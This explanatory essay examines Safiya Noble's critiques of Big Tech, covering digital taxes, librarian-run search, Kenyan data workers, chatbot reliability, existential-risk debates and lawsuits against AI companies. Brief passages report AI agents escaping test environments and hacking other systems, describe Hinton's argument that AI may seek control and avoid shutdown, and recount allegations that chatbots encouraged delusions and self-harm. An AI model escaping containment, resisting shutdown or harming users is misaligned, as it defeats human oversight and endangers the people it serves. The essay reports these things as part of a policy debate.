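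Companies may also pass a tax on. Economists generally think that shareholders bear most of the corporate income tax and workers a smaller part, through lower wages. There is more disagreement about who bears taxes on digital revenue. The economist Enache (2026), in *Are Digital Services Taxes a Viable Solution for the EU Budget?*, told the European Parliament that consumers often end up paying them. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* argues instead that the company may have to absorb the tax, because an extra user costs a platform almost nothing to serve. Google adds a 2 percent fee to ads shown in Britain, but it sells many ads by auction, and advertisers who know about the fee can bid less.

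### Where the taxes stand in 2026

A digital services tax applies to a large company's revenue in a country, whether or not it books any profit there. Britain charges 2 percent on search engines, social media and online marketplaces, and exempts the first £25 million. A company with £1 billion in British revenue would owe £19.5 million, which is about 5 percent of its profit if its profit margin is 40 percent, but 39 percent if its margin is 5 percent. This is a rough way to tax rich companies, but they can't easily escape it by moving profits to Ireland.

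Ten European countries had some version of the tax in place by April 2026, according to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank that opposes these taxes and has no connection with the Fair Tax Foundation. France charges 3 percent and Austria 5 percent. Turkey is cutting its rate from 5 percent to 2.5 percent in 2027, and Canada dropped its tax in June 2025 to revive trade talks with Washington. The revenue is modest, at about $3.6 billion in 2025 for Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria together, according to *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026) by CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies.

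The biggest obstacle is now American trade policy. In June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on US companies, even one with a trade deal, as Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) reported. The Supreme Court had struck down his earlier country-by-country tariffs in February, so it is unclear how he would impose the new one. Still, a government may decide that a few hundred million dollars in revenue is not worth the risk to its exports to the United States.

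The global minimum tax tackles profit shifting more directly. More than 135 countries and territories agreed in 2021 that multinationals with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15 percent tax in each place they operate. If a multinational earns $100 million in a country and pays $5 million in tax there, it owes up to another $10 million. The country where it booked the profit can collect this. Under the original plan, if that country didn't collect it, the parent company's home government or other countries could.

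American companies no longer face that backstop. EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) describes the January 5 deal, which exempts groups with US parents from the rules that let other countries step in, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum taxes. TaxWatch's *Has the Chancellor agreed a $6 billion tax break* estimated that an earlier version of the exemption could be worth about $6 billion a year to Big Tech by 2026. In *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, Milin and Georges still prefer the deal to abandoning the tax.

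Noble's institutions depend far more on domestic U.S. policy, and U.S. taxes on companies have been falling. ITEP's *Corporate America Paid Less Than Ever in 2025* found that 706 profitable corporations paid an average of 10.4 percent in federal income tax, about half the official rate and the lowest in more than 40 years of ITEP's studies. The Fair Tax Foundation notes that federal corporate income tax revenue fell by $70 billion in fiscal 2026. That drop is more than four times the yearly gap behind Noble's figure.

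### A search engine run by librarians

Noble told the podcast that the librarian-run search engines she proposed in 2018 would be a way to experiment with who gets to organize knowledge. She said librarians already have professional standards for the job.

California has already paid for something similar through its state library. The Librarians' Internet Index offered more than 20,000 websites that librarians had chosen and described. It merged with a similar service in 2010, and the combined site closed in 2015. Librarians can select good sources on health or history, but they can't keep up with the whole web by hand. People who have to visit a separate site for serious questions also tend to go back to Google.

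A public search service could now build on an open index of the web, which a group of European research institutions has been developing since 2022 with €8.5 million from the European Union. Anyone can use the index to make a search engine. Librarians could concentrate on the subjects where bad results do the most damage, including searches about groups of people, and leave routine searches, such as those for pizza, to the software.

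Librarians would also bring their own biases. Noble's book criticizes the Library of Congress subject headings, which American libraries use to classify their collections. After students at Dartmouth College objected to the heading "Illegal aliens", the library agreed in 2016 to replace it, but House Republicans intervened and the library did not make the change until 2021. Librarians were more willing to reconsider than an advertising company might be, but they were also more exposed to pressure from politicians.

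Noble compares public search to public media, which she says looks very different from corporate media because making money isn't its main purpose. Some evidence for this comes from a 2009 study by James Curran and colleagues, which compared television news and public knowledge in four countries. Viewers in Denmark and Finland, where public broadcasting is strong, knew considerably more about world affairs than Americans did. Schools and politics also differ between these countries, so broadcasting may explain only part of the gap.

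The Corporation for Public Broadcasting shows the risk of relying on one legislature for funding. Congress used to approve the corporation's money two years ahead to protect it from political pressure. In July 2025 Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved, and the corporation's board voted to dissolve it the following January. A federal search engine would probably attract even more political anger, since every ranking could draw complaints. It would be safer with several funders, such as states, universities and city libraries, so that no single legislature could close it.

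The service would also need staff. Noble wants every campus to have a center for public interest technology and to offer degrees in subjects such as data and society. She said that her center and Jessica Peake of UCLA's law school had surveyed undergraduates, who were very interested in such careers but couldn't find a way in and didn't want to work for a tenth of what Meta pays. Noble expected the report by the end of 2025 and gave no sample size or percentages on the podcast, so the result is only suggestive. Better degrees would help students enter the field, but the salaries depend on whether anyone funds the jobs. Noble looks partly to philanthropists and investors for that money, which is in tension with her complaint about private giving.

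### Data workers, contractors and pensions

Noble also includes workers abroad among the people technology harms. She told the podcast about data workers in Kenya who look at horrific material so that companies can train language models.

*Time* reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers had labeled descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture for OpenAI, to help it build a filter for such text. They worked for a contractor, Sama, and took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover its buildings and benefits. Several workers said the job had caused them lasting psychological harm.

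In 2024 a psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital reported diagnosing post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had done similar work, moderating Facebook posts in Nairobi. The diagnoses show that many people were seriously ill, but not how common the disorder is among moderators, because the people diagnosed were suing Meta and Sama and are not a representative sample. That September, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could face trial in the country, which could make it harder for companies to leave responsibility with a contractor.

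Noble's demands would create some of this work. Somebody usually has to identify examples of racist or violent text before a system can reject it, although software now does more of the sorting. Governments could require better pay, long-term counseling and limits on daily exposure, and make the company that orders the work liable along with the contractor. If Kenya acted alone, it would risk losing jobs to a cheaper country, so the rules would work better in the countries where the AI companies are based.

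Contractors are common at home too. In 2019 Google had about 121,000 temporary and contract workers and 102,000 employees. Companies have fought hard over the laws that define who counts as an employee. In 2020 California voters passed a ballot measure that let Uber, DoorDash and others keep treating drivers as contractors, with limited health benefits. The companies had spent about $200 million to support it.

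France has long required larger companies to share profits with workers, while American law leaves the choice to employers. Karya, a non-profit in India, pays data workers about $5 an hour, far above the local minimum wage, and gives them royalties when it resells their data. Workers can also form a cooperative without a new law, as New York drivers did in 2021 to compete with Uber, but a cooperative has to compete for customers and capital with much richer rivals.

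Noble calls on workers, as investors, to move their pension money out of surveillance firms. This has a precedent at her own university system, which sold its shares in private prison companies in 2015 after Black students campaigned for it. Selling shares doesn't take money from a company, because another investor buys them, and the price will hardly move unless a great many funds sell. Divesting is also difficult for one worker. Palantir, the surveillance company Noble named on the podcast, joined the S&P 500 in September 2024, so anyone whose retirement plan holds an ordinary index fund probably owns a little of it. A union with seats on a pension board has a better chance of divesting, or it could keep the shares and use its votes to press for limits on what the company sells.

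## Chatbots and the dispute over which AI risks come first

Noble also turned her criticism to the chatbots that Kenyan data workers helped to build. They run on large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce language. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly five years after Noble published her book on search. In late 2025 she told Wakelee-Lynch that chatbots are "some of the most dangerous products that we have in the marketplace." Chatbot makers have warned that future systems could destroy humanity, but Noble distrusts that warning.

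### One answer in place of a list

Noble had long objected to how Google ranked web pages, but people could at least scroll down the results and see that sources disagreed. A chatbot gives one fluent answer in a human-sounding voice, and Noble thinks people take it for the best of human knowledge. She thinks correct answers to easy questions make this worse, because people then trust the chatbot with harder ones.

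In May 2024 Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its results for US users. Noble discussed them the next month with Bender and Hanna (2024) in the podcast episode *AI Overviews and Google's AdTech Empire*. She said that a library may hold thousands of volumes that disagree about one topic, while someone who reads a summary may never learn that there is a dispute. Bender described a search about when Mount Rainier might erupt. A satirical Seattle site had joked that geologists expected no eruption in anyone's lifetime, "except perhaps at the very end", and Google's summary attributed the joke to a 2022 study by a state geologist. A list of links would have shown the joke's source. Google's summaries also gave a wrong answer about how many rocks to eat. Google replied to such criticism that many of the screenshots were fake and that hardly anyone asks about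 eating rocks, though people who live near a volcano do ask about eruptions.

Noble also expects chatbots to repeat the stereotypes she found in search. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Researchers asked it to complete a sentence about a white man's job, and it wrote "a police officer, a judge, a prosecutor". For a Black man, it wrote "a pimp for 15 years". Newer chatbots often warn users that a question relies on a stereotype. Noble objects that these warnings shift the blame from the company that trained the model to the person asking.

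She also objects to copying more broadly. She told the hosts of My Robot Teacher that companies take all the copyrighted work they can find and do what they like with it, and she suspects that Google scanned library books partly to train its later AI. Google told Rolling Stone that its models learn from the open web, but its own report on the model behind Bard, its first chatbot, lists books among the training data. Those books could have come from elsewhere, so her theory remains unproven. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that two California judges found fair use for AI companies in June 2025, though one of them said that such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

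In 2023 Noble told Bloomberg that students who let a chatbot write their essays miss what they would have learned by writing. When she tested ChatGPT on her own field, it invented papers and credited them to real scholars who she knew don't like each other, an error that a beginner could not have spotted.

Trials suggest that AI tutors' effect on learning depends on how schools use them. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led use raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. Stronger students gained the most. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades at a US university by 0.37 standard deviations.

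Noble is least convincing on water. She told the podcast that one prompt is like pouring eight glasses of water, about 1.9 liters, on the ground. Co-host Taiyo Inoue replied that estimates vary wildly. In August 2025, Google estimated that a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot uses 0.26 milliliters. That excludes the water used to generate electricity, but even a hundred times as much would be only 26 milliliters. Her complaint about local pollution is stronger. In Memphis, Elon Musk's xAI ran gas turbines at its data center for months before the county issued a permit, and people living nearby breathe the pollution however few resources each prompt uses.

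### Reliability and benefits in late 2026

Noble told Wakelee-Lynch that recent research found large language models to be "a little bit more than 50 percent reliable," but she did not name the research. She may have meant a study of chatbots' answers about the news that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists found a significant problem with 45 percent of the answers, often missing or misleading sources, and major inaccuracies in 20 percent.

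No single percentage can describe all chatbots, because the result depends on the model and the questions. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. In November 2026, it reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). In October, it had reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*).

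These rates cover only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The one with a 59 percent rate would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and decline 16, while the one with a 4 percent rate would answer about two wrongly and decline 38. Noble's complaint about false confidence still applies to some leading products, but the low rate shows that companies can build a model that usually declines questions it can't answer correctly.

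Before the November 2026 midterm elections, a non-profit that tested seven chatbots found that 14 percent of their October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT, which is high for a question like where to vote, and one in three for Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic said that some safeguards may have been inactive during part of the test.

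Medicine provides the best evidence against Noble's suggestion that AI becomes unreliable once the questions are consequential. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of an AI system that diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI (October 2026) reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that the system was right on 83 percent of very hard cases, compared with 36 percent for general physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

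She had also told the podcast that evidence of AI improving people's lives was "hard to come by". At the Clayman Institute's 2026 panel she conceded that AI is particularly helpful for coding, but asked of everything else, "What is the point of any of it?" Better diagnosis is an obvious answer, but Microsoft's study used simulated patients, so it couldn't show whether the system improves people's health. It also doesn't answer Noble's question of who will be able to afford such care. A useful next step would be to test whether real patients do better at clinics that use the system, especially clinics that can't hire specialists.

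### The pause letter and Hinton's reply

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs for a pause of at least six months in the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Musk was among the signers. In the Bloomberg conversation that July, Noble said the signers wanted others to slow down so that they themselves could catch up, and that presenting AI as magic was part of the tactic.

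This explanation fits Musk, who had registered xAI about two weeks earlier, but not Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, professors who signed without having a chatbot to sell. It also can't explain why the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies were already ahead, signed a statement in May 2023 that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

Noble preferred to talk about harms that seem too mundane for science fiction. Police might use data from a period-tracking app to suspect a woman of planning an abortion. Universities use software to predict which applicants will graduate in four years, and Noble, who worked 30 hours a week as an undergraduate, said she would have failed that test. Such things are "not part of the doomsday machine", she said, but many families have reason to care about them. She also took people's fear seriously, saying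 they sense that something will be lost, which for her meant expertise and reliable information. Her remarks on the letter are now more than three years old. Harriot (2026) interviewed her in September for *Is A.I. Going to Murder Us?*, an episode open only to paying subscribers.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak about its dangers. He told Rolling Stone that AI much smarter than people, which could replace them as the dominant intelligence, is "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". He added that bias is happening now and needs urgent action. He ranks the threat from smarter AI higher mostly because of its scale. Gaining control and avoiding being shut down may help a system achieve almost any goal, and if people lost control to a smarter system, they might never get it back.

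Even a small probability of human extinction can make it the largest risk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. If such an outcome killed all 8 billion people, a 5 percent chance would mean 400 million expected deaths. But the 5 percent is a judgment about something that has never happened, whereas police have already arrested Robert Williams because of a false match. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a billion would calculate eight expected deaths.

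Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's AI ethics team, told Rolling Stone that people who fear an AI takeover are often too rich, white or male to suffer much from inequality. This may explain why they overlook other harms, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to fear a takeover.

Experts have not agreed on which AI risks should come first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each chose three of 24 risks as top concerns for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, but only 26.8 percent of experts chose them, followed by the centralization of power at 23.5 percent. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5 percent would have chosen each risk. The leading concerns don't divide clearly into present and future risks, since AI already helps with cyberattacks and concentrates power.

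### Whether one fear crowds out another

Many critics of AI companies argue that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about catastrophic risks, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. People remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophic risks.

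In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophic headlines did rate the impact of present harms lower, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which suggests some distraction. The drop did not appear in the third experiment, which had more participants. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" But participants read only a few headlines once, which is very different from following the news for years, and none of them wrote laws or awarded grants.

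Events in 2023 say a little more about institutions:

- President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, even though extinction had been in the news for months. Trump revoked it in January 2025.
- Google searches for critics such as Timnit Gebru, and for their organizations, mostly held steady or rose. Allowing for general interest in AI, searches about extinction had no clear effect on most of them, though searches for "copyright" fell somewhat. This estimate assumes that no hidden factor drove both kinds of search.
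- The same critics gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of extinction coverage. Followers are a poor measure of influence over policy.
- The Ford Foundation gave Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after $570,000 over five years in 2021. Foundations can take months to decide, so the money may reflect earlier priorities.
- Rich countries have kept reducing air pollution while worrying more about climate change. They might have reduced it faster otherwise.

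This evidence would not convince a determined skeptic, and Britain's AI Safety Summit that November supports the opposite view. Three of its four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British government argued that other international bodies were already dealing with present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments are evidence against the idea that individuals get distracted, but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A summit has a limited number of sessions, so topics inevitably compete for them. Across society as a whole, there is little sign so far that concern about extinction has reduced concern about bias.

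### How capable the systems are, and who gains from the warnings

People who disagree about whether future AI risks are a distraction often disagree more deeply about what AI can do. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said company leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. Noble told My Robot Teacher that "the machines are not smarter than us," because a language model can only learn from what has already happened and will never match human creativity.

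That argument is no longer persuasive. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which had been an open problem in theoretical computer science since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). The models had learned from existing mathematics and still found something new. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models can complete about half of certain technical tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the limit on METR's largely software tasks was about an hour.

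A system that is very good at mathematics won't necessarily seize power, and it can still give someone the wrong polling place. But the evidence makes it much harder to dismiss Hinton's concern as marketing. According to Reuters, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed by December 2026 that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Those incidents could reasonably count as both a present harm to the victims and an early warning of the danger that concerns Hinton.

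Gebru also accuses company leaders of lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) accepts that executives who do this could distract from present harms, but not that their warnings caused the boom in AI investment. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. The companies' lobbying still deserves some suspicion, because Rolling Stone notes that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law while publicly calling for safety.

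A warning can serve a company's interests and still be true, so it is more useful to ask whether the company supports rules that would hurt its business. Requiring expensive tests might help a rich lab by keeping out smaller competitors, while a compulsory delay would hold back the lab's own best products. Hinton had less to gain from his warnings, since he left his job to speak freely.

### Noble's remedies and Amodei's plan

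In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed legislation that would require the most advanced labs to undergo risk assessments and outside testing, and to accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Gebru makes the same charge, though her politics are very different from his.

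Amodei's rules would apply when a model might become dangerous, before it injured anyone, and he relies on government and outside evaluators to enforce them for the protection of the public as a whole. Noble's rules mostly apply after a product has harmed someone or its maker has made unfounded claims. They protect particular people, especially those who already face discrimination, and she wants those people to be able to bring their own lawsuits.

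Each approach misses cases that the other would cover. A simple hiring tool can discriminate despite being far from the frontier of AI, so Amodei's plan would do nothing for the applicants the tool rejects. If a lab were training a model that could help design a biological weapon, nobody would yet have an injury to sue over, so Noble's liability rules would come too late.

Noble and Amodei would both let government stop a company, Noble by abolishing harmful products and Amodei by letting officials block training. Outside testing is also common ground. In 2023 Noble complained that companies launch products on the public with nobody checking for damage first, then put themselves in charge of fixing it. Testers whom the lab neither chose nor paid would answer much of that complaint, especially if they tested for discrimination as well as catastrophic abilities. A legislature could pass both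 sets of rules, and injured people would lose nothing as long as the frontier law did not cancel their right to sue under other laws.

### Consumer law reaches the AI companies

Officials have begun applying existing consumer law to chatbots without waiting for either set of rules. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

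Noble had made similar accusations a year earlier, when she told Wakelee-Lynch that chatbots flatter users and encourage children and vulnerable people to harm themselves. She had predicted in 2021 that attorneys general would lead. The allegations still need proof, and it can be hard to show that a chatbot caused a suicide. Deception is somewhat easier to prove, because the states can compare what OpenAI told parents with what it knew about its product.

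Companies may also be easier to sue over chatbots than over search engines, because they will find it harder to invoke Section 230 for answers their own chatbots composed. Courts have not yet settled the question.

The FTC is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News (October 2026) in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency has not announced any finding against either company. It can order a company to stop a deceptive practice but usually can't fine it for a first violation, so Noble's complaint about small penalties would still apply.

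A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, brings the two sides of the dispute together. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

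The plaintiffs face a difficult case. Private parties who sue under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property, although an organization can sometimes count what it spent responding to the practice it is challenging. A judge may also think that only a legislature should halt an industry over a harm that hasn't happened. But the leaders' warnings, which Gebru believes were partly marketing, also gave their opponents evidence to use against them in court.
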